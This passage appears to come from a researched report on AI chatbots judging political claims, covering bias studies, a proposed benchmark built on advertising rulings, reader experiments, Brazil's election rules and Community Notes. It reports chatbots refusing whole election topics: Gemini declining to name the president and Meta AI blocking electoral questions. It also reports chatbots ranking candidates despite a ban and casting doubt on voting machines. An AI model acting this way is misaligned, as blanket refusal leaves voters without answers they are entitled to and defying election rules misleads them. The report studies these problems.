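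This experiment measured how models interpret a position, and a party's name can be fair evidence of what the position means. A call for an annual assessment of how many immigrants the country needs may well mean something different when it comes from the Freedom Party than when it comes from the Greens. But whether a government closed four hospitals doesn't depend on who says it did, so it would be harder to defend a model whose answer to that kind of question changed with the party named.

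AlDahoul and Zaki asked open-weight models whether 552 politically neutral claims were true or false, adding labels such as "Proud Republican". They compared each model before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. This training made two models more doubtful of posts labelled Republican relative to those labelled Democrat, by roughly 1 and 2.5 percentage points. It shifted another model about one point the other way. These shifts are much smaller than the Austrian ones. The researchers did not run the party test on commercial models.

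They did test whether the seven commercial models rated a claim as more likely to be false when the user had a lower-status job. The same invented user appeared as, for example, a line cook or an accountant, and none of the models rated the claim as more likely to be false when it came from the cook. But when the profile mentioned two earlier posts rated false, the six models that gave scores rated the new claim 1.3 to 7 points more likely to be false on a 100-point scale, and GPT-4o's estimated probability also rose.

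Using a record like that is sensible for a reader with no other evidence, but it would be improper for a South Australian commissioner, who has to decide whether a particular flyer is inaccurate, regardless of how accurate the party usually is. An operator can copy the legal approach by removing the speaker's name before the model judges the claim, unless the claim can't be understood without it.

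### Company tests, parliamentary votes and citations

AI companies have published their own tests. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Republican policy and another for an essay defending the Democratic one. A Claude model then graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

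OpenAI's test, published a month earlier, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. The company found that its models stayed close to neutral on mild questions but did worse on emotionally loaded ones, especially those with a liberal slant. It estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

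Anthropic had an obvious interest in the outcome because it designed the test, chose the grader and published the result. But it released its prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat the work, and it reported that two competitors had scored higher. More importantly, these tests measure tone and effort, so a model would pass if it treated both parties' claims about hospital budgets with the same courtesy and got the same number wrong.

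Independent researchers have tried to place models on the political spectrum. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked models to vote on more than 15,000 real motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and compared the answers with the parties' recorded votes. The models were generally centre-left on economics and agreed least with the conservative and far-right parties. Most were small or old, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and the instructions required them to vote for or against each motion, except in the Spanish test, where they could also abstain. Current assistants usually decline to take a side when a user asks their opinion.

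A model whose political answers match those of the Dutch social liberals may still judge factual claims correctly, and the evidence suggests that the effect of political lean on factual verdicts can be small. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), researchers had a model write passages supporting or criticising a claim before it searched for evidence. The model refused to write one kind of passage much more often than the other, and about half of the documents it found differed between conditions, but the final labels shifted by at most 4 per cent.

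Citations lean more clearly. DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models mostly cited highly credible sources whose audiences were left of centre, even without counting PolitiFact. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues also found that models cited left-leaning news sources more often. This may reflect bias in the models or their search engines, or the mix of reliable sources available online. Either way, a conservative user has some reason to distrust the answer. A model can avoid much of the problem by citing a budget paper or court ruling directly instead of a newspaper's account of it.

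### Unequal verdicts and unequal errors

In *@Grok Is This True?*, the bots' harsher verdicts on posts from Republican-leaning accounts could reflect bias or a larger number of false posts. Counting verdicts can't settle which, as an invented example shows. Suppose two parties each make 200 claims and a model is right 90 per cent of the time about both parties' false and acceptable claims:

| | Party A | Party B |
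|---|---|---|
| False claims | 40 | 80 |
| False claims flagged | 36 | 72 |
| Acceptable claims flagged | 16 | 12 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 26% | 42% |
| Share of acceptable claims flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 31% | 14% |

The model flags far more of B's claims only because B made more false ones. An acceptable claim has the same one-in-ten chance of being wrongly flagged whichever party makes it. A still has grounds for complaint because, through the base-rate problem again, nearly a third of the flags against it are wrong, about twice the share for B. All three percentages can be the same for both parties only if the model never flags an acceptable claim and misses a larger share of B's false claims than of A's.

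Equal numbers of flagged claims can also hide unequal treatment. If the model flagged 60 claims from each party, it might have caught all 40 of A's false claims and wrongly flagged 20 others, while catching only 60 of B's 80 false claims and wrongly flagging none. A platform that aimed for equal numbers of labels would reward the model for this result.

The fairest measure is probably how often a model wrongly flags each party's acceptable claims and how often it misses each party's false ones. Measuring these error rates requires an answer key that doesn't lean. On X, professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters also judged Republican posts inaccurate more often, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from the bots. But a critic who thinks fact-checkers lean left will not accept their ratings as the key. A more persuasive key would use claims that a public record can settle,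 checked by people from both parties who don't know who made them. The studies above mostly measured positions, tone or citations rather than these error rates.

### A test on decided complaints

None of these experiments uses legal rulings as its answer key. Rulings have some advantages over fact-checkers' grades, because a commissioner or judge applies a published test, usually hears from the advertiser, and has to consider opinion, accuracy and materiality separately. How often a model agreed with such rulings would be good evidence of whether it could do similar work.

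South Australia's commission could supply much of the material. It received 155 complaints about misleading advertising in 2018 and 2022. It decided 131 of them and found breaches in 39, while the other 24 had too little evidence. The commission doesn't routinely publish its findings, so researchers would need access to the files. They could add the decisions of New Zealand's advertising board and judgments from Britain and South Africa, as long as the model was given the law that applied to each case. For example, the leaflet saying that Elwyn Watkins had broken a promise fell outside the British ban because it was political, but South Australia's law might well have covered it.

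For each case, the model would see the whole advertisement, the text of the law and the evidence that both sides submitted. It would then answer the legal questions one at a time:

1. Would an ordinary reader take the disputed words as a statement of fact?
2. Is the statement inaccurate on the evidence in the file?
3. Is it likely to mislead, and about what?
4. Is the inaccuracy material?

Researchers would score each answer separately, and only where the ruling covered that question. If a commissioner dismissed a complaint because the statement was an opinion, the ruling contains no finding on accuracy, so the answer key should be blank there.

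Overall accuracy would be misleading here too, because a model that rejected every complaint would be right in 70 per cent of the 131 cases. The researchers should therefore report results for breaches and non-breaches separately. They should also ask several election lawyers to decide a sample of the files without knowing the outcome. If the lawyers match the commissioner only 85 per cent of the time, nobody should expect a model to do so 95 per cent of the time. Cases that divided senior judges, such as the one about the Nkandla text message, should go in a separate set, where a good answer would identify what the judges disagreed about.

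A second round could make the model find the evidence itself. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they replaced the documents a system had found with the right ones. Comparing the two rounds would show how many of a model's mistakes come from poor searching and how many from poor judgment.

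The hardest problem is leakage. A model has probably read about Phil Woolas many times in its training data, so a correct answer may be a memory of the ruling. Researchers have several partial remedies:

- *Recent cases.* The test can use complaints decided after the model's training data ends, with web search switched off or limited to earlier pages. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) includes a check of this kind for scientific claims, but with only ten claims, too few to establish much.
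- *Questions about what the model knows.* For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers asked a model what it knew about various events and excluded 12 that it already knew. This depends on the model reporting its knowledge correctly. It would be safer to give the model only the names and date of a case, ask for the outcome, and drop the case if the model gets it right with reasons that match the ruling.
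- *Disguised cases.* Researchers can change the names, places and figures but keep the legal structure. If a model gets 90 per cent of the original cases right and 70 per cent of the disguised ones, memory probably accounts for much of the difference.
- *Unpublished files.* Dismissed complaints that nobody reported are unlikely to be in any training data. They would have to stay off the internet, and the AI companies would have to agree not to train on the test.

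The researchers should also run the test giving the model only the disputed sentence. Usmanova and colleagues found that on one set of climate claims from social media, a small model given only the wording reached 62 per cent accuracy, higher than any system given evidence. The wording must have contained clues to the labels. If a model can predict the commissioner's rulings without evidence, the test is measuring its use of such clues or its memory.

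With 131 cases, an accuracy of 80 per cent would have a margin of error of about seven points, so the test could distinguish a good model from a poor one but not rank several good ones. The test would be more sensitive to political lean. Researchers could present each disguised complaint twice, swapping the parties' names but keeping the evidence the same, and count how often the model's ruling changed. They could repeat each version several times to allow for random variation. Any consistent difference that remained would be unequal treatment, even where lawyers disagree about the right answer.

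## What happens when an AI system fact-checks, labels or refuses

Even a model that decided complaints as well as South Australia's commissioner would need a way to act on its decisions. It could explain them to the user, label the claim for everyone to see, or refuse to discuss it. Researchers have measured some of the effects of these responses on readers, and the effects differ considerably.

### How the responses compare with legal remedies

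A fact-check is closest to a reasoned finding, such as Justice Olsson's comparison of Labor's school advertisement with the radio interview it misreported. Both sides had argued that case, and anyone can read Olsson's reasons. Chatbots often give much less support for their answers, and an answer that cites no specific source is more like a long label than a fact-check. Wack and Warren classified Grok's answers to people who asked whether posts were true. Only 30 per cent named a source or gave a link, 60 per cent referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence.

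A label serves some of the purposes of a compelled retraction and is better at reaching the people who see the claim. A retraction usually reaches people after the advertisement has, and often reaches fewer of them, whereas a label is attached to the claim, so everyone who sees the post from then on sees both. But a retraction comes from the advertiser, who has to admit the mistake in the commissioner's words, while a label comes from a platform that the advertiser's supporters may distrust. A two-word label also has no room for the correct figure.

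An AI system's refusal to write an advertisement resembles a withdrawal before publication, but it is much weaker in practice. Campaign workers can write the advertisement themselves or try another model, so the refusal mostly just delays them. The delay is longer for an independent candidate than for a party with its own copywriters.

Refusing to judge a claim is different from judging it, although companies sometimes use one filter for both. If a voter asks whether the government closed four hospitals, as a leaflet claims, and the chatbot replies that it can't discuss elections, the leaflet stays in circulation and the voter learns nothing. The closest legal equivalent is when the Electoral Commission of South Australia closes a complaint for lack of evidence, but a topic filter doesn't assess any evidence.

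A model could sensibly decline to put the false quotation about abortion into a Labor leaflet and still explain Leanne Castley's position to any voter who asks.

### What AI fact-checks do to readers

The best-known experiment found that AI fact-checks can make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 published political headlines, half of them false. Participants saw the headlines alone, with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, with the option to see those fact-checks, or with fact-checks written by people. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it.

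The researchers measured discernment, which is the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points when participants had to see them, a change small enough to be chance. The effect on belief depended on the verdict:

| Headline and ChatGPT's verdict | Headlines | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
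| True, called true | 3 | Not significant |
| True, called false | 4 | −13 points |
| True, unsure | 13 | Not significant |
| False, called false | 18 | Not significant |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9 points |

The human fact-checks worked mainly by persuading people that true headlines were true, and hardly changed belief in false ones. This seems to be why ChatGPT didn't help even though it caught 18 of 20 false headlines, since it had confirmed only three true ones. The harmful effects in the table are based on only six headlines, so their exact size isn't reliable.

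He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested a far better model in two experiments with 705 Americans, published in July 2026. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-5.1 with web search. One drew on left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning outlook, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. Participants rated how much they trusted eight headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each with a chatbot and then rated it again. In the first experiment everyone used both chatbots for four headlines each, and in the second people chose one. These were the average changes in trust:

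| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, even when the chatbot leaned against the user. A chatbot that seemed politically distant raised trust by less when a true headline was unwelcome to the participant's side, but the chatbot's politics made no difference for other true headlines or for false ones. Given a choice, 89 per cent of liberals and 64 per cent of conservatives still chose the chatbot that shared their politics.

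Wrong verdicts on true headlines lowered trust about as much as right ones raised it, so the benefit depends almost entirely on accuracy. The chatbots in these experiments were right about 80 to 91 per cent of true headlines. The cheap model that passed only 52 per cent of PolitiFact's true and mostly true claims would do much worse. With the first experiment's figures, its average effect on trust in true headlines would be 0.52 × 0.93 − 0.48 × 0.96, or about 0.02, because its right and wrong verdicts would nearly cancel out.

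These results probably overstate somewhat how much the chatbots helped. No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so part of the change may come from asking people again. Participants also had to discuss every headline, which few people do while scrolling.

A survey experiment in *@Grok Is This True?* also found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, partisans split over Grok's but not over Perplexity's. The two chatbots in He and colleagues' study had no reputation, so their results fit with this split if a chatbot's reputation divides people more than the slant of a particular answer does. USAPP (2025), a blog on American politics at the London School of Economics, described another experiment that put different kinds of fact-check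 under simulated posts. Its author concluded that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with misinformation.

The effect of a model abstaining is less clear. ChatGPT's uncertainty made false headlines more believable in 2024, but the word "unverifiable" made them less believable in 2026. The wording may explain the difference. ChatGPT often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information, which a reader could take as mild support, while "unverifiable" sounds more like a criticism. A model that abstains should therefore state what evidence exists and what is missing, so that readers don't have to guess from its tone.

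### When only some claims carry a label

Labeling some claims can also affect how people judge unlabeled ones. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect in a 2020 paper. In an experiment with 5,271 people, they attached warnings to some false headlines. Participants who saw the warnings rated the unmarked headlines as slightly more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. A second experiment found the same pattern in what people would share.

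Readers can reasonably take the absence of a label as some evidence that a post is true. Suppose that 40 of 100 posts are false, and a platform labels half of the false ones and none of the true ones. Of the 80 unlabelled posts, 20 are false, so the chance that an unlabelled post is false has dropped from 40 per cent to 25 per cent.

How much a reader can infer from a missing label depends on how many false posts are labelled, and on X few are. Among posts that users had asked Grok about, Wack and Warren found Community Notes on 7.0 per cent of those Grok judged false and 1.6 per cent of those it judged true. Grok judged about 486 of every 1,000 posts with a verdict to be false. At those rates, notes would appear on 34 of these and on eight of the others. Of the 958 posts without a note, Grok would have judged 452 false, or 47 per cent, compared with 49 per cent of all 1,000. By Grok's verdicts,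 then, a post without a note is only slightly less likely to be false than the average post.

Pennycook and colleagues also found that marking some true headlines as verified eliminated the implied truth effect and even reversed it slightly, presumably because readers no longer took a missing label as approval. On X, contributors to Community Notes can write that a post is accurate, but X's rules keep these notes from appearing under the post. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and raters called them helpful more often than notes that alleged a problem.

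Some studies have found that mistaken warning labels reduced trust in accurate content, which is known as the tainted truth effect. A platform that labels more posts, so that readers don't assume the unlabelled ones are true, will usually make more of these mistakes. It is more sensible to label fewer kinds of claim, cover those kinds thoroughly and publish the list. If readers know that a platform checks every quotation attributed to a candidate but no economic forecasts, they have no reason to assume that it has approved an unlabelled forecast.

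### Refusing a whole subject

A company can avoid most political mistakes by making its chatbot refuse anything about elections. Google restricted Gemini this way for the 2024 elections, and in March 2025 the news site TechCrunch found that Gemini sometimes refused even to name the sitting US president and vice-president. Meta AI did much the same in Brazil until early 2026. In March 2026, the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio) asked chatbots roughly a dozen questions, such as whom to vote for, who was standing and whether Brazil's voting machines were reliable. Meta AI systematically blocked electoral questions.

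Suppose again that a wrong verdict does 9 units of harm and leaving a voter without an answer does 0.9. If a model is 98 per cent likely to be right about who is standing, answering has an expected harm of 0.02 × 9 = 0.18, a fifth of the harm of refusing. If it is only 70 per cent likely to be right about a disputed budget figure, the expected harm of a verdict is 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, so it should abstain. Refusing the whole subject treats these questions alike and withholds the evidence that an abstention would include.

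The case for refusing to recommend a candidate is better. The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots before the October 2025 election by giving them voter profiles drawn from the range of parties. In more than half of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first, whatever the profile. Voters cannot check a recommendation against a document as they can a quotation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles already keep their models from volunteering political opinions.

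### Brazil's ban on recommending candidates

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE, from the Portuguese name) runs the country's elections and writes many of the rules for them. *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reports that the court approved new rules on AI on 2 March 2026. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bars companies that offer AI systems from ranking, recommending, suggesting or prioritising candidates or parties, even when a user asks. The systems also may not give opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone politically, "directly or indirectly".

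ITS Rio ran its test again in May, about two months after the rule took effect. ITS Rio's *Boca de IA* (2026) gives the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates:

| Chatbot | March | May |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

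The average rose after the ban, but Meta AI accounts for all of the rise. The average of the other six fell from 77 to 74 per cent. Meta had replaced the model behind its chatbot in April, which probably explains Meta AI's increase better than anything the court did. With so few questions, one answer also moves a chatbot's score by eight or nine points. The test shows fairly clearly that the companies weren't complying in May, but it can't show that the ban backfired.

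Because no court had yet settled the rule's meaning, ITS Rio also read it strictly and counted any ranking as a violation. Several chatbots declined to name a best candidate but then listed the candidates by poll standing, much as a newspaper would. Banning such lists would make it hard for a chatbot to describe an election, but allowing them means a company could steer voters through the order of the names.

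Enforcement was slow. In April, The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reported that chatbots were still answering the forbidden questions and that the rules set no specific penalty. The resolution also requires internet companies to file compliance plans, and eleven platforms did so, according to Mendes's *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (2026). OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) is dated 16 August, seven weeks before the first round of voting. That same month, Lopes's *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (2026) described a study by the campaign group Eko in which chatbots made mistakes about the election and sometimes suggested candidates. By September, prosecutors were investigating the platforms and had asked the court about its meetings with AI companies, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação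 de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026).

In tests just before the vote, chatbots appeared more restrained. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) found that chatbots first declined to pick a candidate but then picked one. They got most facts about the election right but cast doubt on the voting machines. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reported a survey by the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and research institute. The chatbots avoided recommending anyone, but 98.7 per cent of the answers that named both President Lula and his main rival, Flávio Bolsonaro, named Lula first.

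Caparroz points out that that figure needn't reflect a political preference, since Lula was the sitting president. But the order in which candidates are listed can influence people, which is why the ACT prints its ballot papers with candidates' names in varying orders. A chatbot could vary the order just as easily.

The ban on disfavouring a candidate "indirectly" could also stop chatbots from providing useful fact-checks, because read literally it might cover a finding that a candidate's claim is false. The court is unlikely to have wanted that, but a cautious company may block such fact-checks anyway. A safer rule would ban recommendations and state that chatbots may check factual claims.

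The resolution restricts drafting much less. It specifically forbids AI systems from writing election advertising that amounts to political violence against women, and from making sexual images of candidates. The court would hardly have needed to single out one kind of advertisement if the general ban on favouring or disfavouring already covered every leaflet, so a Brazilian campaign can probably still use a chatbot to write an ordinary attack on an opponent.

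### Agreement between opponents in place of a judge

Under X's Community Notes, no single official or company decides, because a note appears only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful.

The scoring works roughly like this. The system predicts each rating as the sum of four parts:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

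It then finds the values that best fit all the ratings. Suppose the first two parts add up to 0.4 for everyone, and raters' viewpoints are either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Eighty left-leaning raters give note A the top mark of 1, and twenty right-leaning raters give it 0. All hundred raters give note B 0.8. Both notes average 0.8, but a slant of −0.5 explains most of note A's support, so its helpfulness score is only 0.1. Note B has no slant and scores 0.4. The real system also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.

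Since 2025, X has let developers submit AI-written notes, which are labeled as such and rated by the same people as human notes. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) report that raters found the 1,614 notes by their own system more helpful on average than human notes on the same posts. In the version of the analysis that separates raters by group, the advantage was about ten points out of 100 among neutral and left-leaning raters and about one point among right-leaning raters.

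X nevertheless displayed only 13 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. Timing is a likely cause. AI systems could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and get fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

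AI can also draft new notes from ones that people have already written. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes a method called Supernotes, in which a language model writes several drafts and a simulated jury of varied raters picks the one most likely to win agreement. Contributors rated the chosen notes more helpful than the best human notes.

The main weakness of the system is how little it covers. Wack and Warren compared it with Grok on 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about in early 2026:

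| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Typical delay | 59 seconds after the request | 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok |
| Posts with a visible note | – | 3.3% |
| Posts about politics and government with a visible note | – | 2.7% |
| Can confirm that a post is accurate | Yes | No |

Nobody wrote a note on 84 per cent of the posts, and about one in five of the rest ended up with one on display. Seven hours is much faster than the five business days in which ECSA hopes to resolve a complaint, but a popular post may have had most of its readers by then. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, in *Asking Grok* (2026), examined 169,137 exchanges and concluded that Grok and Community Notes run in parallel, without coordination.

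Grok and Community Notes could work together. Grok answers quickly, but its answer depends on one company's model, and usually only a few people see it. A note takes longer, but it appears to everyone who opens the post, and only after raters have agreed on it. When many users ask Grok about the same post, X could turn their requests into a draft note and send it to raters within minutes, which would remove the delay that held back Li and Bakker's system.

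Community Notes' agreement requirement suits some claims much better than others. Left and right can usually agree that a candidate didn't say certain words. They are unlikely to agree on whether the Affordable Care Act meant "taxpayer-funded abortion", so no note would appear, which is arguably the right result in that case. The requirement works poorly when the evidence is clear but one side won't accept it. An official can still rule against a party then, but Community Notes displays nothing, and readers can't tell the post from one that nobody has checked.

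### One leaflet with three kinds of claim

Suppose that a leaflet attacks Dana Reid, an invented member of a state parliament, in three lines:

- Dana Reid: "We should close country hospitals."
- Reid is soft on crime.
- Re-elect Reid and you'll pay a new tax on the family home.

The parliamentary record shows that Reid said, "We should close country hospitals only when we cannot staff them safely." Reid voted against minimum sentences for burglary and voted for a larger police budget. The party's published policies contain no tax on family homes, but Reid declined in an interview to rule one out.

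| Line | Best response to a voter | Label, if a platform needs one |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation | A fact-check: the leaflet cuts the sentence short and so changes its meaning | "Quotation cut short" |
| "Soft on crime" | No verdict, but both votes | None |
| The new tax | Abstention on the forecast, with the policy and the interview | None |

The quotation is the easiest line to judge, but it is also the easiest to get wrong because the leaflet's words appear in the record in exactly that order. A model that only searches for the phrase will pass the claim. A model that reads the whole sentence can be very confident in its judgment, and it should show the voter that sentence so they can see what the leaflet left out. It shouldn't call the line a lie without evidence of who shortened the sentence and why.

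The leaflet calls Reid "soft on crime" without the supporting quotations that made the phrase an opinion in *Hanna v Sibbons*, so a court might take a stricter view. Either way, the model can help the voter by supplying the missing votes. If it added that Reid was not soft on crime, it would only be replacing the leaflet's opinion with its own.

Nobody can yet check the forecast that Reid will support a tax, but a reader may conclude from it that the party already plans one. The model's answer can include the fact that no published policy contains such a tax. Leaving out the interview would wrongly make the forecast look baseless. Adding only that a tax "is possible" would repeat the kind of vague answer that made false headlines more believable in the 2024 experiment.

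A platform should label only the quotation and say what is wrong with it. Labelling the whole leaflet "false" would also discredit an opinion and a forecast that nobody has disproved. The narrower label carries some risk of implied truth, because readers may assume that the other two lines passed a check. A link to the full answer, which covers all three lines, reduces that risk for readers who open it.

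Suppose a worker for Reid's opponent gives a model the three lines and asks it to write the leaflet. The model should write it, with changes. It can quote Reid's sentence in full or paraphrase it accurately. It can put the burglary vote under "soft on crime", which strengthens the attack and makes it easier to defend as an opinion. It can replace the forecast with the claim that the evidence supports. The result might read: "Dana Reid would close country hospitals that can't find staff. Reid voted against minimum sentences for burglary. That's soft on crime. And Reid won't rule out a tax on your home."

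The leaflet is still hostile, and it omits the police budget. The model has no duty to add it, since readers expect a leaflet to argue for one side and Reid's campaign can respond. The model might mention the vote to the worker, who would want to know how Reid's campaign will reply. If the worker insists on the shortened quotation, the model should refuse to write that line, explain why, and write the rest.

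Without access to the record, the model couldn't detect that the quotation was wrong. Refusing on suspicion would penalise campaigns whose quotations are genuine. A better course is to ask for the source, leave a gap for the quotation and write the rest in the meantime.

The purpose of a request also matters. Reid's own campaign may want a rebuttal, which has to repeat the shortened quotation to correct it. A teacher may want an example of a misleading leaflet for a class, and the model can write one about an invented candidate. A filter that blocked the sentence wherever it appeared would stop both requests, as well as a voter's request to check whether Reid really said what the leaflet quotes.
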